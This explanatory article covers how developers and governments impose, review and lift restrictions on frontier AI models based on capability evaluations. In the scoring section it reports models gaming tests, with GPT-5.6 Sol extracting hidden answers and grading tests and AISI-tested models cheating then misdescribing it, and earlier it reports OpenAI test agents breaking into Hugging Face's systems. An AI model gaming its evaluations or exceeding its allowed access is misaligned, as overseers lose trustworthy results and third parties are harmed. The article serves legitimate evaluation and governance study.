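# Restricting AI models on the basis of evaluations: when to impose, review and lift restrictions

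## What an evaluation-based restriction is

An evaluation-based restriction is a limit on the use of an AI model, imposed by its developer or a government because testers or experts have concluded that the model could help cause serious harm. The limit can be small, such as one disabled feature, or total, as when a developer keeps a finished model off the market. Companies have written rules for such restrictions since 2023, and in 2026 both companies and the US government restricted some of the most capable models. Doctors and courts have long made similar decisions about when a test result justifies restricting a patient, how severely, and for how long.

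### Models, deployment and tests

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, use the term loosely for systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones now available. Regulators wanted a measure they could count, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher. These thresholds identify models that deserve scrutiny, but someone has to test a particular model to learn whether it can do harm.

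To *deploy* a model is to make it available for use, whether to the public, to chosen customers or to the developer's own staff. A restriction can apply at any of these points. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom CyberScoop quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Deployment is widest for *open-weight* models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developers cannot recall the copies.

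People often confuse benchmarks, capability evaluations and tests of safeguards. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which researchers use to compare models. A high score in mathematics is little evidence of whether a model is dangerous. A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can carry out a specific harmful task or help a person do it. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, points out that a model which seems to lack an ability may display it under different prompts, with more tools or after further training. Evaluators therefore have to try to draw the ability out, which is called *elicitation*. They also measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at the task with the model than without it.

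A test of safeguards checks how well the model's training to refuse, the filters on requests and the monitoring of accounts protect against misuse of a dangerous ability. A "red team" plays the attacker and tries to get the model to give forbidden help. In the version the Carnegie primer describes, the team certifies the safeguards only if its attempts to get that help fail.

A decision about release usually needs evidence about both capability and safeguards. A model with a dangerous ability may be fit for release if its protections hold, and a model without the ability doesn't need those protections. The format of a test doesn't determine which kind of evidence it yields. DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre, yielded both kinds. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes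 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models' capability was limited on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, where they were generally about 50% accurate and the best reached about 67%. They also answered most of the questions that they had flagged as potentially dual-use, which is evidence about their safeguards.

### The six parts

Every evaluation-based restriction has six parts, whether or not anyone has written them down. In an invented example, a company has trained a model that reads program code unusually well, and its staff worry that criminals could use it to find flaws in software before the software's makers can fix them.

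| Part | What it is | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that sets off the restriction: a threshold of capability or risk, plus a standard of proof | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without expert help; two separate test teams must judge this more likely than not |
| Finding | The conclusion drawn from evaluations about whether the model meets the threshold | The model breaks into 6 of 40 well-defended programs, and both teams conclude that it does |
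| Measure | The limit itself | No public access; 50 vetted security firms may use the model to find and repair flaws |
| Decision-maker | The person or body that imposes the limit | The chief executive, on a safety committee's advice |
| Term | The period for which the limit holds before it lapses or needs renewal | 90 days |
| Exit condition | The evidence, stated at the start, that would end the limit | Outside testers spend two weeks trying to get attack help past the request filter, and fail |

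The division is useful because people can agree on one part and disagree about another. An expert might accept this company's trigger but doubt that 6 programs out of 40 meet it, while a customer might accept the finding but think a closed launch is excessive. Unless someone separates the parts, the two will seem to be making the same objection.

Real restrictions often lack a part or specify it only vaguely. OpenAI limited its model GPT-5.6 Sol to a few partners in June 2026 but maintained that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI limits its newest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). So there was a measure, but the company's own trigger had not been met. In another case, Amodei said, as quoted by CyberScoop, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we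 can improve our misuse classifiers", the filters that detect harmful requests. The quoted statement suggests an exit condition but includes no test that the filters must pass and no end date, so the restriction would last until someone acted to lift it.

Companies have been more specific about the decision-maker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy under which the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" had the final say on whether a model was likely to have reached a threshold, and also decided any questions of deployment. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board.

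### From company pledges to law

The trigger and the measure come from an idea called the *if-then commitment*. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, whose author helped develop the idea in 2023, the commitment is that if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. In the primer's example, a model could advise a malicious novice well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to store it securely enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

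The appeal was partly political, because people who expected dangerous capabilities within a year or two could sign the same commitment as people who thought they would never arrive. The sceptics would expect to pay for little more than the tests. The primer's author thought that whether such a commitment is wise depends on how large the risk is and what the protections cost.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a company safety policy along these lines in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found that nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting deployment,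 so not every policy included a promise to hold a model back.

In practice, the "then" at first mostly meant extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and so released the models with heightened protections. They also warn that outsiders have few ways to check whether companies keep such promises. No standardised external audit existed, and a study had found that companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

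Lawmakers then adopted the same structure. Signatories of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Both arrangements leave the choice of threshold largely to the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* criticizes both company frameworks and compute thresholds for covering what developers must do as capability rises but hardly addressing which customers may have access to that capability.

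In June 2026, a US executive order invited developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review for up to 30 days before release. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal legislation that would go further. One of its proposals, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, was to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. This would make the if-then commitment a legal requirement.

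### Company policy, government request, binding order

A developer may restrict a model under its own policy, at a government's request or because of a legal order. The restriction looks the same to a customer who cannot get the model, but the reason for it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to challenge it or know when it will end.

Under a company policy, the developer sets the trigger for a restriction, judges whether it has been met and decides when to lift the restriction. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months in 2026 on this basis. Amodei defends such steps as a way to show rivals that responsible practice is possible and draw them into matching it. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that when a company sets, judges and ends its own pause, nobody outside can confirm that the pause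 took place. This objection is strongest for delays in training, which outsiders cannot see. A closed launch is easier to verify because customers can see that they have no access, though they still cannot check the reasons.

(News coverage has blurred these two things. CyberScoop described Anthropic's six-week delay of November 2026 as a delay to a model's public release. WPXI and Tech Trenches both describe it as a delay to pretraining, the initial stage of building a model. The pause on general release until the misuse filters improved was a separate step, and only that step restricted the use of finished models.)

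A government request has no legal force of its own. The clearest example is the GPT-5.6 Sol launch. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed to the request, seeing this as a path to a public launch. It was unclear who decided which customers got access. OpenAI's announcement described a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Quartz (2026) judged that the arrangement went beyond the voluntary review framework, since it produced a government-curated customer list. It is also unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used an export-control order to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic's *Statement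 on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

A directive of that sort is a binding order. The developer must obey whether or not it accepts the finding, and it cannot lift the restriction itself. A government can issue such an order without giving much explanation or opportunity to appeal, though one might expect both when compliance is compulsory. Brad Carson, who heads a political action committee that favours AI safety rules, accepted in Gold's report that governments may recall dangerous models, but he called the handling of the Anthropic case "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

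Law can also make a company policy binding. If a Californian developer promises in its published framework to withhold certain models, Senate Bill 53 requires it to comply with that framework, even though no official chose the threshold.

### Two errors and who pays for them

Whoever decides whether to restrict a model can err by restricting a harmless one or releasing a dangerous one. "Harmless" here means that releasing the model as planned would add no serious harm. This may be because the model lacks the feared ability, because its safeguards hold, or because it offers attackers nothing they can't already get from other models and tools. In the last case, its *marginal risk* is low.

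The developer of a wrongly restricted model loses sales and perhaps its lead. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. People who would have used the model also lose. This was OpenAI's main objection to the Sol arrangement, and it named cyber defenders among those who go without the best tools. In the invented case above, an engineer could use the model to find and repair the same flaw that a burglar could use it to find. A hospital whose software supplier is not among the 50 vetted firms keeps a weakness that the model could have helped to remove.

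If the company releases a dangerous model, the same hospital may be attacked through the same weakness, though it has no contract with the developer and had no say in the launch. Bengio and colleagues note that developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their systems create, which gives a company deciding alone a reason to favour release. An official probably favours caution, since the public will blame him more readily for an attack than for a late product. Tech Trenches doubts that caution costs a company much, noting that Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay. But the rise is weak evidence, because an index provider was adding the stock that same day.

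A stricter trigger catches more models, which prevents more dangerous releases but also leads to more needless restrictions. Only better evidence can reduce both errors together, and it tends to arrive late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

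The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice and correct. An attack has victims who can complain, but when nobody finds a flaw because the model was unavailable, there is no trace of the missed opportunity. A decision-maker who has restricted a harmless model can lift the restriction next month, and the main damage is the lost time. A developer that has released a dangerous model can withdraw it only if it runs on the developer's own servers, which rules out models with open weights, and an attacker may have used it by then.

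## Writing the trigger

Companies define the thresholds in their triggers in some detail but leave the standard of proof mostly to judgment. Yet the best-known designations of 2025 were all made under uncertainty, with three developers adding protections to models they had not shown to be dangerous.

### What the trigger can measure

Most companies tie their triggers to capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for abilities that meet five conditions. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm. The harm must be severe (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), impossible to cause with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A developer can test for such an ability before release without guessing who the attackers will be. But the test shows only what could happen, and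 the result depends on how well testers elicit the ability. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

A trigger can instead rest on estimated risk, which also accounts for how likely the harm is. Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are close to risk triggers. Under the 2025 wording, reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Risk is the right thing to assess, but estimating it requires numbers that nobody has, such as how many people would try to build a weapon and how many would fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

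Risk estimates also change when competitors release new models. If another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its requirements, as long as this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it remains more protective than the other developer. This is reasonable in a single case, where the model adds little risk. But if every developer does the same, each can cite the others as a reason to relax its requirements.

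Some triggers respond to failing safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyberattack test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule the company introduced afterwards for its most serious monitoring alerts. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies an event, a deadline and a default, which few capability triggers do. But it works only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed, and a developer that tests its safeguards lazily will find few failures.

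The easiest trigger to apply is a proxy such as training compute, which a developer knows in advance and an official can check. But proxies become less reliable over time. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training, so a model can become more dangerous while its compute count barely changes. In late 2026 the company's leaders proposed using a different proxy, perplexity, alongside other evaluations to set limits on very advanced systems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because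 they come from its internal code.

Proxies are more useful for deciding which models to test than which to restrict. In 2024 Anthropic scheduled a full assessment for each fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. An error in that rule leads to a late or unnecessary test, which is much less serious than a wrong restriction.

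### The thresholds now in force

OpenAI classes a model as *High* if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and *Critical* if it opens a new one. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. In cyber, it means removing the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. If a model is Critical, OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would suffice.

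Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's newest thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold its staff call CB-1 applies when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons of these kinds. CB-2 covers novel weapons. The policy has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic reserves the right to pause development in any circumstances, so any restriction on cyber grounds under this policy is at the company's discretion.

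Google DeepMind added an earlier stage, the "Tracked Capability Level", in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* requires assessment and proportionate mitigation when a model reaches this level, before it reaches a Critical Capability Level.

OpenAI's higher cyber threshold and Anthropic's higher biology threshold differ in more than subject:

| | OpenAI: Critical, cyber | Anthropic: CB-2, chemistry and biology |
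|---|---|---|
| What the model makes possible | Working attacks through unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or a novel attack from start to finish on hardened targets | Design and use of a novel weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |
| Part played by people | None, or only setting a high-level goal | A well-resourced team, for instance with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
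| Point of comparison | None in the threshold itself | The same team with only the best AI models of 2023, which would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Terms left to judgment | "many", "hardened", "novel" | "functionally substitute", "potential" |

Evaluators can check much of the cyber threshold by having the model attack software and seeing whether the attack works. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a novel pathogen, and the biological threshold also depends on what a human team would do with the model's help. Evaluators must infer from partial evidence whether a model has crossed that threshold, so doubt is likely to last longer in biology than in cyber.

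### Reached, not ruled out, early warning

The strictest standard requires a positive finding that the model has *reached* the threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study.

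A trigger worded as "cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic adopted a version of this trigger in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If its staff cannot make that case, the stronger safeguards apply.

An *early warning* is a test score set below the threshold. If $T$ is the threshold score and $m$ is a safety margin, the warning comes at $T - m$, so the developer acts while the model is probably still below $T$. The other two standards concern $p$, the probability that the model has the dangerous ability. "Reached" requires a high $p$, while "cannot rule out" requires only that $p$ is not negligible. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's defines "high" or "negligible" numerically.

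The first designations used the weaker standards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections. The company had not determined that the model could significantly help people with basic training to make CBRN weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer for its user, as High in biology (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for CBRN weapons. It added protections without concluding that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level and, like the other two companies, put its system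 on sale.

By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though every new model could have High cyber capability, in effect a presumption that needs no finding about the particular model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but set no date for a final finding.

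The final finding took 25 days. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI released it with limits on its most advanced cyber functions. In October, OpenAI also designated the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra as Critical (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026).

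Anthropic's biological findings have remained more hedged. Anthropic considered that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessments. It later designated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. "Likely" falls between "reached" and "cannot rule out", and it is unclear how much evidence separates it from either.

### The argument for acting on doubt

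The case for restricting a model before anyone has shown it to be dangerous depends on four premises:

1. If the model has the ability, releasing it as planned could cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Tests tend to understate ability, so a model that scores just below the threshold may well be above it.
3. Further testing can settle the matter within a reasonable time.
4. The restriction costs little compared with the possible harm, and the developer can lift it.

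If all four hold, the developer should restrict the model and keep testing. How much doubt is enough depends on the stakes. Let $D$ be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and $R$ the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restriction has the lower expected cost when $pD > (1-p)R$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{R}{R + D}.$$

A probability of about 2% justifies the restriction if $D$ is 50 times $R$, but the probability must exceed 20% if $D$ is only four times $R$. The same doubt can therefore justify a filter on questions about pathogens, which doesn't affect most users, but not a closed launch. This makes the 2025 decisions easier to defend, because the developers added safeguards and still released their products.

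The fourth premise is weakest in cyber, because defenders lose a useful tool for as long as the restriction lasts. The third may fail in any field. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but warned that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If more testing brings no more certainty, a restriction meant to last until the tests are finished has no clear end point.

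### Can anyone disprove "cannot rule out"?

Critics can object that no result would satisfy this standard, so that, taken literally, it would restrict every capable model permanently. If a model fails a test, someone can always suggest that better prompts, better tools or another month of work would have made it succeed. A developer that treats every result as a lower bound on the model's ability has already accepted this reasoning.

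Companies don't take "cannot rule out" literally. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as High rather than Critical, and Anthropic concluded in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 did not need the protections of the level above ASL-3. They evidently mean that they cannot rule the ability out with their usual confidence. This makes the objection narrower but harder to dismiss, because they have not stated what their usual confidence is, and so nobody outside the companies can tell when a model qualifies for release.

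A safety margin and a date for further testing are a partial answer. The margin replaces an open-ended doubt with a score, so the capability counts as ruled out in a model that scores below $T - m$, even though some doubt remains. The date prevents a developer from extending the restriction merely by leaving the question open. OpenAI had no such date for Astra, but it reached its finding quickly enough that a deadline of a month or two would have been practical, though a biological study may need longer.

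Choosing the margin is difficult. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in training scale between a tested model and the threshold. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its existing techniques. It replaced the sixfold requirement with informal estimates of how further progress would affect results.

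A margin in test scores needs less forecasting. A developer can estimate how much of a model's ability a first test tends to miss by recording how far past models' scores rose when a second team spent more effort on elicitation. The jump from one model to the next can be too large for any sensible margin to cover, so each new model needs its own test. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

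### How a threshold shifts

Vague words leave room to decide what a threshold means after the test results are in. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the clearest case. In February 2026, the company reported that it was getting harder to rule out that the threshold had been met, and published a version that referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the pace of progress. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed.

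Anthropic's reason for these choices was that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and productivity can double without any. Anthropic described the April change as a clarification. But a company whose researchers had become twice as productive could have been over the threshold in February, on one reading, and was clearly under it in July. Anthropic settled the meaning when it was already hard to show that its models were below the threshold, and both times it chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach.

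The CB-2 threshold changed in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires a model to be able to replace a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a novel weapon. A model that greatly speeds up a competent team's work might have met the first version, but it would not meet the second unless it could also replace the specialist. The new threshold is more precise and probably harder to reach. Anthropic adopted it before judging Opus 5.5.

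A vague trigger can also favour caution. OpenAI described Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which matches the route to Critical that requires "many hardened real-world critical systems". But the expert-led tests it reported covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have read "many" loosely out of caution. Another company could read the same word strictly to avoid a designation.

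Nobody can write a perfect threshold for an ability that no model yet has. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company always had the right to revise its policy. A developer can keep that right and still limit when revisions take effect. It could apply new wording only to models it has not begun to test, and report how any model already in testing fares under both versions.

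### A weak trigger rewritten

Suppose the invented company from the previous section had begun with this trigger:

> We will limit access if we cannot rule out that the model gives significant help to cyberattackers.

The sentence doesn't define "significant", set a margin or describe a result that would clear the model. A testable version is longer:

> Before testing begins, we will list 40 widely used, fully updated programs. Two teams will test the model on each program, using a version that does not refuse requests, the best available tools and up to $5,000 of computing per program. The model succeeds if it produces a working attack through a flaw unknown to the program's makers, with no human help after the first instruction. If either team records five or more successes, the model has reached the threshold and we will limit access. If the higher of the two teams' counts is two, three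 or four, we will limit access for 45 days while both teams repeat the test with improved tools and further training of the model. If both counts are below five on day 45, the limit ends. If neither team records more than one success, we will impose no limit under this trigger.

The company's model, which broke into six programs, has reached the threshold. A model that broke into three would face the provisional limit, which serves the same purpose as "cannot rule out", except that a second result below five can overturn it. The margin of three programs is enough only if extra effort rarely adds more than three successes, and the company would have to check this against its earlier models. The second round needs no margin if the teams have made that extra effort by then.

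The choice of numbers is still a matter of judgment. A security expert might object that five successes are too many, or that a criminal gang would spend far more than $5,000 on a valuable target. The company could answer the second objection by raising the budget and running the test again.

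## Producing the finding

Evaluators get from a threshold to a finding in seven steps. They describe the threat, choose tasks that represent it, draw out the model's ability, score the results, compare them with what people can do, have experts review the evidence, and write a conclusion. Mistakes in the early steps are the hardest to repair, because careful scoring can't make up for testing the wrong task.

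### From a threat to tasks

A threat scenario specifies who the attacker is, what they can afford, what they want, and which part of the work they would give the model. The invented company worries about criminals who could not find software flaws themselves. Its evaluation tasks must require a working attack, because a model might explain such flaws perfectly and still be unable to exploit one.

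Evidence from automated tasks takes the fewest resources to collect. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A program checks the string, so evaluators can run the same task on every model and compare the results. But each challenge tests only one skill. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attacker must complete many linked steps.

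One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which test separate skills, but this high score did not guarantee that it could combine those skills. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them. It drew no conclusion about well-defended networks, because the range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

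AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a later version of the same model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. If the two versions were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The later version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, which the earlier one had never finished, so it was probably better. A finding about the first version would not have covered the second, although both had the same name.

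AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range was easier to break into than a real network of the same design because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a standard Windows protection was off, and there was no security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

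Expert red-teamers can avoid these artificial conditions by testing a model on real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, describes how the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote a working attack. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several versions of the software, including the latest. This is very strong evidence of ability, because nobody planted the flaw. But one success doesn't show how often the model would succeed. When a model fails, the red team may only have prompted it poorly. Irregular also withheld the technical details while the software might still be vulnerable, so other experts could not immediately check the result.

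### Drawing out the ability

A model's score depends heavily on its *harness*, the software that manages its memory and tools. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that rival developers could not use. Researchers have good reason to prefer the lower figure for ranking models fairly, but someone deciding whether to restrict a model should give more weight to the higher one if an attacker could build or obtain a similar harness.

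Computing budgets have a similar effect. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on AISI's first two ranges and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing spent during the attack. In symbols, if $S$ is performance and $C$ is computing, then roughly

$$S = a + b\log_{10} C,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and range. Each tenfold increase in computing brings about the same gain, $b$. The researchers saw no plateau, so a model that fails with one budget may succeed with a larger one.

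Evaluators should therefore choose a budget that fits the attacker in their scenario. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, which almost any criminal could afford. AISI expected better tools, larger budgets or human guidance to improve the results, and called them "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But the misconfigured router raised the results. It is unclear which effect was larger, so "floor" describes the models' ability on that range more safely than it describes the danger to real companies.

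### Scoring when models cheat

METR measures ability as a *time horizon*. It gives models software tasks and records how long people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

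| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each of the three rules has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success credits the model with engineering work it never did. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The best choice depends on the threat. If the threshold concerns automated research, an answer obtained by cheating is poor evidence of ability, but if it concerns hacking, breaking into the grading system is part of what evaluators are looking for.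 Evaluators should write the rule before testing, as the invented company did when it required an attack on the listed program through an unknown flaw.

All five models that AISI checked for cheating in cyber tests cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, so asking them is not enough. Someone has to read the logs, or build a monitor to read them and check what it misses.

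### Comparing the model with people

A finding about uplift needs a comparison group, because some people would succeed without the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked independently in a real laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that represent making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

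The trial mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, this is weak evidence that the models were useless. The designers expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

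Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models either lowering or raising the chance of success. People with models reached 21 of the 22 monitored steps at higher rates than people without them. More of them also succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), though that difference could be due to chance.

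The trial is good evidence against a very large average effect from the models of mid-2025. It cannot clear a model under a "cannot rule out" trigger, because an attacker may be better at using models than the average participant. All participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. The trial also could not show that a novice would manage alone, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. But in December 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that models were helping non-experts do laboratory work previously beyond them. Both findings can be true if models help more with particular procedures than with the whole project.

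Tests that measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans have a similar problem with their comparison group. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and relied on estimates for the rest. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR drew its human times from a very small, biased sample of its staff's peers. If the people in the sample are unusually slow, every model's time horizon will look too long.

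### Tests that are too easy or already known

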